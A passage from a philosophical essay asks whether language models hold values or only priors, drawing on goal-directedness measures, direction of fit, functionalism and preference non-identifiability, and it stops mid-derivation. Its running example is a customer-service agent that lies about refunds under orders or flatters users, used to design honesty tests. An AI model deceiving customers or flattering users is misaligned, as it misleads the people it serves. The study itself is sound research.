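- To value an outcome is to be disposed to produce it, or to behave in a way that an interpreter could read as wanting it.
- A loaded die is disposed to land on six, and a thermostat is disposed to bring a room to 20°C.
- A language model's prior is a disposition to produce some outputs more than others.

It seems to follow that the die values sixes, the thermostat values warmth and every prior is a value. The deflationist also merges values and priors, but does so by reducing values to priors. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* makes the related complaint that interpretationism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems.

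The premise about language models is true of only some priors. A reference distribution is a disposition of the base model, but training frequencies and inductive biases aren't dispositions of a finished model. The argument could therefore show at most that reference distributions are values.

The premise about the die and the thermostat seems undeniable as far as the dispositions go. Some philosophers also accept part of the conclusion, though few would attribute goals or attitudes to the die. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat has goals in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes.

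The remaining premise, about valuing, is too weak. One repair is to require that the disposition survive irrelevant changes, such as rewording a question. This rules out some dispositions that depend on a particular phrasing, but the loaded die still meets the requirement, since it favours six on any table, whoever throws it.

Sensitivity to content is a better test. A loaded die fails it, because if someone swaps the painted six and one, the die will favour ones. The loading acts on a side of the cube, whatever number is painted there. The thermostat partly passes. It responds to the temperature at its sensor, so it will let the room go cold if someone holds a candle next to the sensor. An interpreter can at least describe this as a false belief about the room, a description with no counterpart for the die.

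The thermostat is less flexible in its choice of means. If the heater breaks, it keeps sending the same signal. A person who wanted to be warm would close the window, light a fire or find a coat. These acts have only their result in common, so a list of how often the person does each one wouldn't show what connects them.

A further repair is to ask how much better the desire predicts behaviour than a simpler description does. "The die wants to land on six" predicts the same throws as "the die lands on six half the time", and the second description is at least as short, so an interpreter has no reason to ascribe the desire. This test also explains why the others matter. When a system responds to content and changes its means to an end, simple frequencies predict its behaviour less well, and a description in terms of wants can predict it better.

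### Measuring the gain in prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea with a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it is pursuing some utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome.

The hypothesis has to allow for incompetence, because a clumsy agent can still have a goal. So for each level of success that an agent could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

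$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where U is the utility and β measures how reliably the agent pursues it. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more often. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the system's real choices, minus what random guessing among the n options would give:

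$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often the left or the right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = log 2, which also gives an 80% probability of approaching the cheese. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

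Under the same formula, a mouse with a habit of always turning right scores zero for cheese. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right in 90% of trials, the mouse's score rises to 0.37, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

| Mouse | Gain from "it wants cheese" | Gain from "it favours one side" |
|---|---|---|
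| Approaches the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always approaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns right; cheese on the right in half of trials | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always turns right; cheese on the right in 90% of trials | 0.37 | 0.69 |

A gain over random guessing is therefore not enough to answer a deflationist, who explains the behavior as a habit. In the bottom row, the cheese hypothesis does quite well against random guessing but not against the habit hypothesis. For a language model, the comparison should be with the best available description in terms of priors, such as the reference distribution. MEG doesn't make this comparison, although it would be a natural extension.

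MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a small simulation where an agent crosses a windy grid while trying not to fall off a cliff. The score for the intended goal fell as they made the agent's choices more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still acted optimally. Many policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it.

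A MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher asks about. If the outcome is a mouse's final position, the mouse that always turns right gets the highest possible score for wanting to be on the right. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. The researcher needs an outcome outside the text that the text can influence. The score can also change when the situations change, as it did when the cheese moved. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past conversations isn't enough. MEG excludes trivial cases like the die, but a thermostat can still score well for room temperature, so distinguishing thin goals from values still requires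 considering flexibility and breadth.

### When a prompt reverses the pattern

All these tests assume there is a stable pattern to find, which Congdon doubts. A model told to play a villain reverses its apparent beliefs and desires at once, and he argues that something a single prompt can reverse is a "hyper-contextual prediction" rather than a psychological state. He allows that some preferences persist across contexts, such as the support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models, but thinks these are few. The shifting stances reported in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also support his doubt. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise ask whether models' outputs are stable enough for an interpreter to explain them as promoting goals, and reach only a tentative conclusion.

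Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model may be too erratic to have quasi-desires in some areas and still have many in others. Similarly, a person whose taste in music changes with the company can still want to stay alive. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a model can have some quasi-desires. Finding out whether honesty is in a particular model's core requires measurement.

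It also matters which system has the quasi-desires. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract of Chalmers's talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the quasi-agents we talk to are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. The villain and the helpful assistant could then be two quasi-agents with different desires, without either being inconsistent. But values tied to one conversation are much less useful to a developer, who wants to know how the model will behave in future conversations.

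Human role-play suggests a more exact way to handle these cases. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) describe two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard who follows her everywhere. Ascribing desires to the queen predicts the game far better than studying the players' neurons would. But Keeling and Street deny that the queen has a mind, because an explanation with only Roberta's and Callum's minds is simpler and more robust than one that adds minds for the queen and the bard. For example, nothing about the queen could predict that the players would stop for pizza when the doorbell rings.

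Keeling and Street don't think this verdict carries over to chatbots. They argue that if interpretationism is true, it is at least plausible that the characters in these conversations have minds of their own, though whether an assistant's values belong to a character is a separate question. Their test can still count against attributing a value to a model. If a model is honest as an assistant and deceitful as a villain, "it follows the script it is given" describes both behaviors, and attributing two opposite sets of desires seems unnecessary. But that description would fail if the villain broke character whenever a lie was about to harm a real person. An interpreter would then need something else to predict when the role-play stops, and a concern for honesty or for people's safety would be an obvious candidate.

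### The tests applied to the three cases

The model that answers 42 when asked for a random number values 42 on the barest dispositional account, but on hardly any other. The habit is robust, but so is the die's. If the model desired 42, the desire should show up elsewhere. For instance, given a choice of lotteries, the model might pick the one most likely to draw that number. Without such evidence, attributing the desire to the model predicts nothing beyond its usually answering 42. The hypothesis that the model aims for numbers that look random does somewhat better, because it covers both the avoidance of endpoints and the move to 37 when the experimenters ruled out 42. But that is still a very thin goal, and imitation of how people answer such questions would explain the same results.

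If a model keeps choosing the parrot over the property law when the options swap places, their content clearly matters. If one ranking reproduces most of a model's choices, it is also a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because a hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, and a hundred scores are much shorter than a list of 4,950 preferences. How consistent such rankings are has to be measured. But a hundred numbers recording how warmly the training text describes each outcome would be just as short. If they predicted the choices equally well, the ranking would be a real pattern without being evidence of values.

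The main weakness of this experiment is that the model only outputs a letter, which has no effect on whether anyone receives a parrot. MacDermott and colleagues expect their measure to reveal little in such cases, and the model has no chance to pursue an outcome by different means. A better test would give the model tools and a task in which its actions decide which outcome happens, then block the easiest route. If the model found another way to the same outcome, warm descriptions of parrots would not obviously explain its behavior.

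The honest customer-service agent affects more than its own text, because the customer ends up either correctly informed or misled. An experimenter could vary the records so that the company owes a refund in half the cases and nothing in the rest. An agent that always promises a refund would score zero on MEG for informing customers correctly, like the mouse that always turns right. An agent that was right 95% of the time would score about 0.49.

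A deflationist could say that the second agent has merely learned to repeat the records. To test this, the experimenter could plant a mistake in some of them, one that the agent can detect from the customer's receipt. An agent that repeats records would pass the mistake on, whereas one that aims to inform the customer should correct it. The experimenter could also restrict the agent to a few standard replies, none of them quite accurate, and see whether it picks the least misleading one or tells the customer where to get a full answer. Success across these tests would be good evidence that the agent has a quasi-value of honesty and, if interpretationism is true, that it values honesty.

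The explicit order to deny the refund complicates this, because most of the models lied far more often when given it. The description "it does what the company tells it" predicts those lies without mentioning honesty, but it doesn't predict the truthful replies under the business incentive alone. An interpreter would need to attribute both a tendency to obey and a weaker tendency towards honesty to a model that told the truth under the incentive but lied under orders.

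## Values as states with a different job from beliefs

An interpretationist can attribute obedience and honesty to the customer-service agent without looking inside it. Functionalists instead identify a mental state with whatever inner state does a particular job. This job, called its functional role, consists of what typically causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On a functionalist account, a value is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action and persists when beliefs about how to achieve its end change. It also doesn't change in response to evidence that the world fails to match it, so people who value honesty don't value it less when they learn that most people lie.

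A represented probability has a different role, because evidence of this kind should change it. So two states that a model learned from the same data could still differ in the way a value differs from a prior.

### The shopper's list and the detective's list

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates the difference with two lists. A man buys what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "butter" is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should go back for butter, whereas the detective should correct his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move people to change the world.

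Anscombe also distinguishes predictions from expressions of intention. "I'm going to fail this exam" could be either. A student who predicts failure can cite evidence, such as not having studied, while one who intends to fail has a reason, such as wanting to get out of the course. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that such a reason shows why the agent finds the outcome attractive and isn't evidence that it will happen. A model that says it will tell a customer the truth could likewise cite as evidence that assistants usually do, or give as a reason that the customer would otherwise lose money. But its training text contains both kinds of answer, so the model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its reply.

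In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith explains direction of fit in terms of dispositions. When someone has a perception that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to make p true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer a counterexample for belief and another for desire. Fred remains sure that it won't rain even though he admits that the black clouds make rain look likely. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing. On Smith's account, Fred's belief should tend to disappear and Sue's desire for the team to win should tend to endure.

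Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds an example in which the belief is reasonable. A lecturer draws two equal lines, measures them, and then draws arrowheads on them that make one look longer. The lines now look unequal to the lecturer, who rightly still believes they are equal.

Sobel and Copp conclude that no version of Smith's test avoids both the counterexamples and circularity. One repair is to say that a belief disappears when the person accepts a contrary perception as accurate. But accepting it as accurate is itself a belief, so Smith's definition of belief would rely on the concept it was meant to explain.

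### Defining mental states together

David Lewis had already proposed a way to define several mental states at once. In Lewis (1972), *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, a detective tells people gathered in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each did. The listeners have never heard these names, but they learn what the names mean from the story. X is whoever did what the detective says X did, and likewise for Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who fit the story, they are X, Y and Z.

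Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of the same kind. It contains what everyone knows about how mental states depend on perception, lead to behaviour and affect one another. If we replace "belief", "desire" and the other mental terms in the story with variables, the terms name whichever states jointly fit it. Beliefs and desires help to define each other, but this isn't a vicious circle, because the definition also relates the whole group to perception and behaviour.

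The fit can be imperfect. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, Y is still the person who matches the rest of the story. Similarly, in *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis counts a state as a desire if it fills the role well enough. The examples of Fred and Sue therefore don't refute this approach. Lewis's definition also doesn't specify what the states are made of, and he allows that artificial intelligences might fill the roles with states very different from those in a human brain.

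A model with nothing like beliefs therefore can't have desires either. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have suitable representations of the world. One of their examples is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. Using probes, the researchers could determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited this activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence of a belief-like state. To find a desire-like state, researchers could edit a state that represents an outcome and see whether the model starts pursuing the new outcome by whatever means are available.

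### Three tests for a value

Suppose an agent gives each outcome o a score U(o), and believes that action a leads to o with probability P(o | a). On a simple theory of choice, it takes the action with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o) - c(a)$$

where c(a) is what the action costs in other things that the agent cares about. This formula doesn't include how often other agents take the action. A model that only reproduces what is usual would work differently, choosing each action about as often as it expects an agent in its position to choose it.

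Imagine that the customer-service agent gives a correctly informed customer a score of 10 and a misinformed one a score of 0. A truthful chat message informs the customer 90% of the time and a truthful letter only 20%, so their values are 9 and 2 before any costs. An experimenter can now make three changes:

- **The evidence about frequencies.** The experimenter shows the agent convincing records in which most service agents lied about refunds. The two values stay at 9 and 2, so an agent that values honesty should remain truthful. A model that follows what is usual should lie more often.
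- **The action that reaches the outcome.** A fault means that only 10% of chat messages now get through. The value of the chat message falls to 1, so the agent should send a letter. A model with a habit of answering truthfully in the chat should carry on doing so.
- **The stakes.** With the chat working again, the experimenter makes the truth expensive for the company, whose profits the agent also cares about. The agent should stop telling the truth once the cost passes 9. If the customer has twice as much to lose, so that informing them scores 20, the limit should rise to 18. A mere habit gives no reason to expect the limit to move in this way.

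The numbers are invented, but the pattern of changes doesn't depend on them. In the table, "prior" means a represented probability in the frequency test and a learned habit in the other two tests.

| Case | Another choice turns out to be usual | A different action leads to the outcome | The stakes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers 42 | Value: it still answers 42. Prior: it gives the usual answer. | Entering 7 makes a screen show 42. Value: it enters 7. Prior: it enters 42. | It can buy better odds of drawing 42. Value: it pays more for better odds. Prior: it has no steady price. |
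| The model chooses a parrot over a property law | Value: it still chooses the parrot. Prior: it switches to the law. | The model knows that the two buttons have the wrong labels. Value: it presses "law". Prior: it presses "parrot". | The parrot gets more expensive. Value: it gives up the parrot at some price. Prior: the price has no consistent effect. |
| The agent tells a customer the truth | Value: it stays truthful. Prior: it lies more. | The chat fails. Value: it sends a letter. Prior: it keeps using the chat. | The customer has more to lose. Value: it accepts a higher cost. Prior: the limit doesn't move. |

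No single test is enough. The model that Jang and colleagues studied kept answering 42 through a series of corrective prompts, so that answer might well pass the frequency test, as a stubborn belief would. If 42 is only a habit, the other tests should reveal it. A model could also pass the frequency test because it didn't believe the new evidence, just as Law's lecturer doesn't believe that the lines are unequal. Researchers therefore need to check that the model's estimate has changed.

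Failing a test doesn't prove a value is absent either. A model that values fitting in has a good reason to copy others once it learns what they do. People's desires can also adapt to what they expect to get. Law cites Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than Indian men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggests the women had grown content with poorer health because they knew care was less available to them.

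### Wanting something and valuing it

The role described so far fits any desire, including ones a person would rather not have. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants to resist it, and who wants to act on the desire to resist. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. Another addict, whom he calls a wanton, has conflicting desires too but doesn't care which one he acts on. Lewis's account of valuing as desiring to desire is similar, but Frankfurt also requires the person to want the desire to lead to action.

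In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are still just desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority. He distinguished what moves people from what they judge worth doing. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking this would be good in any way.

*AI Wellbeing*, by Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, applies a related distinction to machines. The philosopher Chris Heathwood separates being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Another philosopher, Warren Quinn, had imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though nothing about radios need appeal to him. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that an artificial agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action only when it reasons its way to the action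 from its basic goals, which would exclude rote habits. On this view, a model that answers 42 out of habit is disposed to give that answer but is not genuinely attracted to it.

Models can also criticise their own tendencies. A model asked to review a conversation might write that it flattered the user and shouldn't have. If this criticism has no effect on what the model does, it meets neither Frankfurt's condition nor Watson's, because a wanton could describe his own addiction accurately.

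A better test would let the model write standing instructions for its future conversations, in a setting where users rate flattering replies higher. If the model wrote an instruction against flattery and later followed it even though this lowered its ratings, its criticism of flattery would work much like a second-order volition. The simulated characters in *AI Wellbeing* already have some of the mechanisms this would require. They periodically use a language model to draw general conclusions about their own values, store these in memory, and consult them when they plan the next day.

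Testing Watson's condition requires comparing the model's judgements with its actions. If recommendations of honesty like those Yuan and colleagues recorded also led a model to be honest under pressure, its judgement would meet Watson's condition. A model that recommends honesty and then lies might be weak-willed, or its advice and its actions might just be unrelated habits.

### The argument that a model is a pure predictor

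A model that predicted the words of a self-critical person would also criticise itself. This suggests a more general argument against attributing any values to language models.

Pretraining changes the parameters only to make the model's probabilities match a text. When the two disagree, the training program corrects the model rather than the text, as the detective corrects his list. To continue the story of Linda and David, the model has to represent David's desire for the job. But representing someone's desire means having a belief about that person, and the detective can know that the shopper wants butter without wanting any himself. The decoding procedure turns the model's predictions into text without needing a further state that favours one outcome. So the model has only belief-like states, and when it answers honestly, it is predicting what an honest assistant would write.

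This argument also applies to the tests above, since a good enough predictor would predict that an honest assistant would send a letter if the chat failed, and would give up more if the customer had more to lose.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer a different objection, that models are "stochastic parrots", which learn to predict words without representing what the words are about. They reply that representing the world can help a model predict text, and that human thought also relies heavily on statistical learning. These are good replies, but they don't refute the pure-predictor argument, which assumes that the model represents the world very well. Goldstein and Levinstein separately discuss whether models have stable dispositions to act, and consider the question open.

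The argument is weaker in its account of training, which describes pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies instead of giving it a text to match. When a reply scores badly, training changes what the model does, which is more like correcting the shopper than correcting the detective's list. Goldstein and Levinstein defend representation in models using theories on which a state's function depends on what a selection process favoured it for. The same reasoning could support desires. If training kept a state because it produced truthful replies, its function may be to produce them. Hubinger and colleagues describe some reinforcement learning as conditioning a predictor, which offers a way to resist this conclusion if the description fits current assistants.

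The direction of fit also seems to change when a model writes. During pretraining, the next word is already fixed, so the model can get it wrong. In a conversation, the decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose the next word, as if someone took the detective's list and went shopping with it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in which features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. We could call this a prediction of how the line will end, but it also seems to guide the model towards that ending.

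A shopper uses a list to decide what to buy, but also to notice and correct mistakes. An experimenter could look for this kind of correction in an AI agent by editing its earlier messages so that it seems to have invented a refund policy. A pure predictor should treat those messages as evidence that the assistant lies and become more likely to continue the lie, whereas a model that values honesty should correct the false statement.

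The pure-predictor view would explain the model's behaviour poorly if the model kept correcting the record however many lies it found, and could still accurately predict that other assistants with such a record would go on lying. A defender of the view can say that the model is predicting an honest person, who would correct their mistakes. But that explanation should get weaker as the experimenter adds more lies, because five lies suggest a dishonest speaker more strongly than one does.

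### Language agents with written goals

Even if a language model is a pure predictor, a larger system that contains it might have desires. *AI Wellbeing* makes this case for language agents, such as the simulated character who planned a Valentine's Day party. The best candidate for such a desire is a sentence in the agent's memory that begins "You desire that". The program feeds the agent's goals to the language model when planning, and also uses them to decide whether the agent should pay attention to something new.

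These sentences fit the functional role of desires unusually well. They have meaning, and they affect what the agent does roughly as desires should in everyday psychology. They are also separate from the agent's beliefs, which makes them easy to test. An experimenter could change the party's location in the agent's memory and expect the agent to direct guests somewhere else, whereas deleting the goal should end the planning. No one can yet separate goals from beliefs so neatly in an ordinary language model.

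*AI Wellbeing* raises a difficulty with the example of a novelist who gives each character detailed beliefs and desires and works out what each would do next. The characters' states also seem to play functional roles, yet few people think the characters really want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the characters to a marionette. They suggest that a system has no mental states of its own if the explanation of each of its actions depends on someone else's mental states about that action.

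This condition creates a problem for attributing values to the Assistant, the character that Marks and colleagues describe. If the network has beliefs about what the Assistant would say, and these explain what the Assistant does say, the Assistant looks like the network's puppet. The natural reply is that the network is part of the agent. *AI Wellbeing* compares the language model in a language agent to its cerebral cortex, and a person's cortex is part of the person. That seems reasonable for an agent with its own memory and goals, but it is less convincing for a character that shares its network with thousands of others, including villains. *AI Wellbeing* also doubts that language models outside such agents have desires stable enough to count as agents.

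Goldstein and Levinstein later consider agents that write software. These break a task into smaller goals, test their code and try something else when it fails. The functional role requires changing the means to an end in this way. They also discuss the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. That could reflect an understanding of the other player's position, but it could also be an effect of the earlier text in the prompt, so this result is much weaker evidence than an agent's behavior on a long software task.

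They see three complications. A user's prompt sets the agent's goals, the agent starts each session without memories, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Where the goal comes from doesn't seem to matter for its functional role, since an employee can want to finish a task that someone else assigned. The point about memory doesn't apply to agents that keep files between sessions. Millière's point is more serious for values, because an agent may pursue working code very flexibly at a user's request without having any standing concern for honesty.

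### States that do both jobs

Smith's account assumes that no single state can be both a belief and a desire. Some philosophers disagree and call such a state a "besire", a term that *Towards a Procedural Deontology* explains. Law imagines that someone will pay you a vast sum if you believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you manage to believe it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it. Law argues that because these are different kinds of reason, they can apply to the same state without contradiction, and that one state could likewise have both directions of fit.

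A model's expectation that it will answer honestly could be a state of this kind, both accurately predicting the honest answer and helping to bring it about. If so, a deflationist couldn't rule out that the expectation is a value by showing that it is a prior. Researchers would have to test for each role separately.

On a more radical view, which McCormack (2023) attributes to Alex Gregory and argues against, a desire to do something is a belief that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that really counts in its favour. If Gregory is right, evidence can change what someone values, but only if it is evidence about reasons. The fact that most service agents lie isn't by itself evidence that there is a good reason to lie, so the frequency test still applies. But if a model stopped being honest after hearing a new moral argument, that wouldn't show that it had never valued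 honesty.

Sinhababu defends the opposing view, that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. For example, someone might argue a model out of honesty by appealing to its concern for the customer's welfare. If someone could do so without appealing to anything the model already favoured, the model's honesty would look more like a belief.

### A role that lasts for one conversation

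Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One of their replies, like Chalmers's account of quasi-agents, is that each conversation produces a different agent. So an agent playing chess can want to win without caring about the poem the user requested the day before.

They also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain behaviour that looks unstable, such as expressing opposite opinions to different people. But almost any reply might please someone, so this proposed goal needs the same tests as any other value. For instance, if a user makes it clear that they would be happier with blunt criticism, a model that aims to please should stop flattering them.

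An example in *Reduction of Mind* can help us think about values that depend on the prompt. Lewis imagines two calculators that are identical except for the position of a switch, which selects which of two registers stores the number to carry. In both machines, the state of the register selected by the switch records that number, so it would be misleading to say that they carry numbers in different ways.

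A prompt might work like this switch. Different conversations could activate different states in a model, each of which made it honest, and the model could still have a standing disposition to form such states. But if one prompt activates a state that favours honesty and another activates a state that favours deceit, the only description that fits both cases is that the model takes on whatever goal the prompt supplies. The agent in a particular conversation might then want to be honest, but the model wouldn't have honesty as a value, meaning a standing state that guides its choices across situations.

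## Why choices alone do not fix what is prior and what is value

Suppose researchers knew a model's complete policy, meaning what it would do after every possible prompt. They could tell from this alone whether the model is honest in every conversation or only in some, but not how much of that honesty comes from a prior and how much from a value. The same difficulty arises when we try to separate an agent's goals from its skill in reaching them, or its desires from its beliefs. It takes a special form in language models because developers often train them by combining a reward with a starting distribution.

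### Goals and the skill to reach them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would make the observed choices good ones. It generally assumes that people pick the best option, or miss it only at random. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and the planner p turns a reward into a policy:

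$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner p contains all of the person's competence and all of their biases. An observer who sees only the policy π has to infer both p and the reward R, and almost nothing constrains the answer. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

A customer-service agent might tell the truth despite a business reason to mislead customers, but lie when the company orders it to. At least five pairs produce exactly this policy.

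| Reward | Planner | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|
| Truth scores well, obedience scores better | Picks the best action | It values obedience above honesty |
| Only truth scores | Picks the best action, but gives in to orders | It values honesty and is weak-willed |
| Everything scores 0 | Produces this policy whatever the reward | It values nothing |
| Whatever the agent in fact does scores 1, all else 0 | Picks the best action | It values each of its own replies |
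| Only falsehood scores | Picks the worst action, but gives in to orders | It values deceit and is hopeless at it |

The pair with a reward of zero is the purest form of the deflationary view, since all of the behaviour comes from the machinery and none from the goals. At the other extreme, the pair that rewards whatever the agent does makes every habit a value. Reversing both the weak-willed agent's reward and the planner's use of it gives the deceitful agent, which behaves the same way because the two reversals cancel.

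These differences would matter to anyone who used the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine designed to maximise a person's unknown reward. Whatever the machine does, at least one reward that can't be ruled out would make its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half the greatest possible.

### Why the simplest pair need not be the true one

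Preferring simple explanations is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems for ordinary learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of its shortest program.

If a planner and a reward fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward produces that policy. That instruction is short, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a pair in which the agent values nothing, where the reward is zero and the planner ignores it. The pair that rewards whatever the agent does is just as easy to build. Both are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

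A pair that people would find reasonable probably has to contain more information than the policy does. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A policy only has to record what people would pay. A reasonable pair also has to determine how much of each price is due to the irrelevant digits, and why the digits influenced the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this rather than prove it, and support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

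Favoring the simpler explanation doesn't help distinguish a planner-reward pair from its reverse either. Negating both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program, so "it values honesty" and "it values deceit but acts against its values" are about equally simple.

Attempts to get around the argument don't look promising. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name, but they would need to know the true pair already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out both extreme pairs, but it doesn't rule out a pair that uses the zero reward in half of all situations and rewards whatever the agent does in the other half.

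The conjecture is about humans and may be less true of some machines. If a program searches for the action with the highest score, the shortest description of its policy presumably already contains the score and the search. The true pair would then be about as simple as the extreme ones, but a preference for simplicity would still give us no reason to choose it over them.

### Beliefs and desires

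Now suppose everyone agrees that an agent is perfectly rational, so that the planner is no longer in doubt. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a, s)$$

Here P(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s of the world, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state. Each term in the sum is a probability multiplied by a utility, and choices depend only on the product. We can pick any positive number c(s) for each state, multiply the probability by it and divide the utility by it:

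$$P'(s) = \frac{c(s)\,P(s)}{K}, \qquad U'(a, s) = \frac{U(a, s)}{c(s)}, \qquad K = \sum_s c(s)\,P(s)$$

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to one. The new expected utility of every action is the old one divided by K, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

Two agents can have different beliefs and different values and still make the same choice. For example, a service agent might have to tell a customer whether the company owes a refund while the company's records are down. One agent is 80% confident that it does, and values a correct answer at 1 either way. Another agent thinks the chances are even, but values a correct answer at 1.6 if the company owes the refund and at 0.4 if it doesn't. Both agents assign an expected utility of 0.8 to "you are owed a refund" and 0.2 to the opposite answer, so both tell the customer that the company owes a refund.

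The two agents still make the same choices after they learn from new evidence. Suppose each finds an email that is three times as likely to exist if the company owes the refund as if it doesn't. The first agent's odds that the refund is due rise from 4:1 to 12:1. The second agent's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, but it cares four times as much about the case in which the refund is due, so it still chooses like an agent with odds of 12:1. Offering bonuses for correct answers won't distinguish the agents either if the second also values a bonus four times as much in that case.

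Economists and statisticians usually avoid the problem by assuming that some prizes are worth the same to a person in every state. In a 1990 paper, *State-Dependent Utilities*, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the probabilities we infer from the person's choices then depend on which prizes we assume this about. In a simplified version of their dollar and yen example, with invented rates, a dollar will be worth 100 yen if the first of two parties wins an election and 200 yen if the second wins. A woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the first party wins and one that pays a dollar if the second does. If dollars are worth the same to her whoever wins, she thinks the parties are equally likely to win. If yen are worth the same to her whoever wins, she thinks the first party has a two-thirds chance.

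This ambiguity affects the choice between the parrot and the property law. The description "AIs gain the legal right to own property" leaves the consequences open. A model might reject it because it expects bad consequences, or because it dislikes the idea regardless. Even a ranking that fits all of a model's choices perfectly could combine its forecasts with its values.

### Training with a KL penalty

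When developers train a language model on a reward, they often look for the policy π that does best on this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward r(x) of the texts the model writes. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference distribution π<sub>0</sub>, and the positive number β sets its strength.

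*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the KL penalty is needed because, without it, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. For example, a model trained without the penalty on a perfect reward for poems would write the same best poem every time.

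With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. To find it, we write the objective out as a sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

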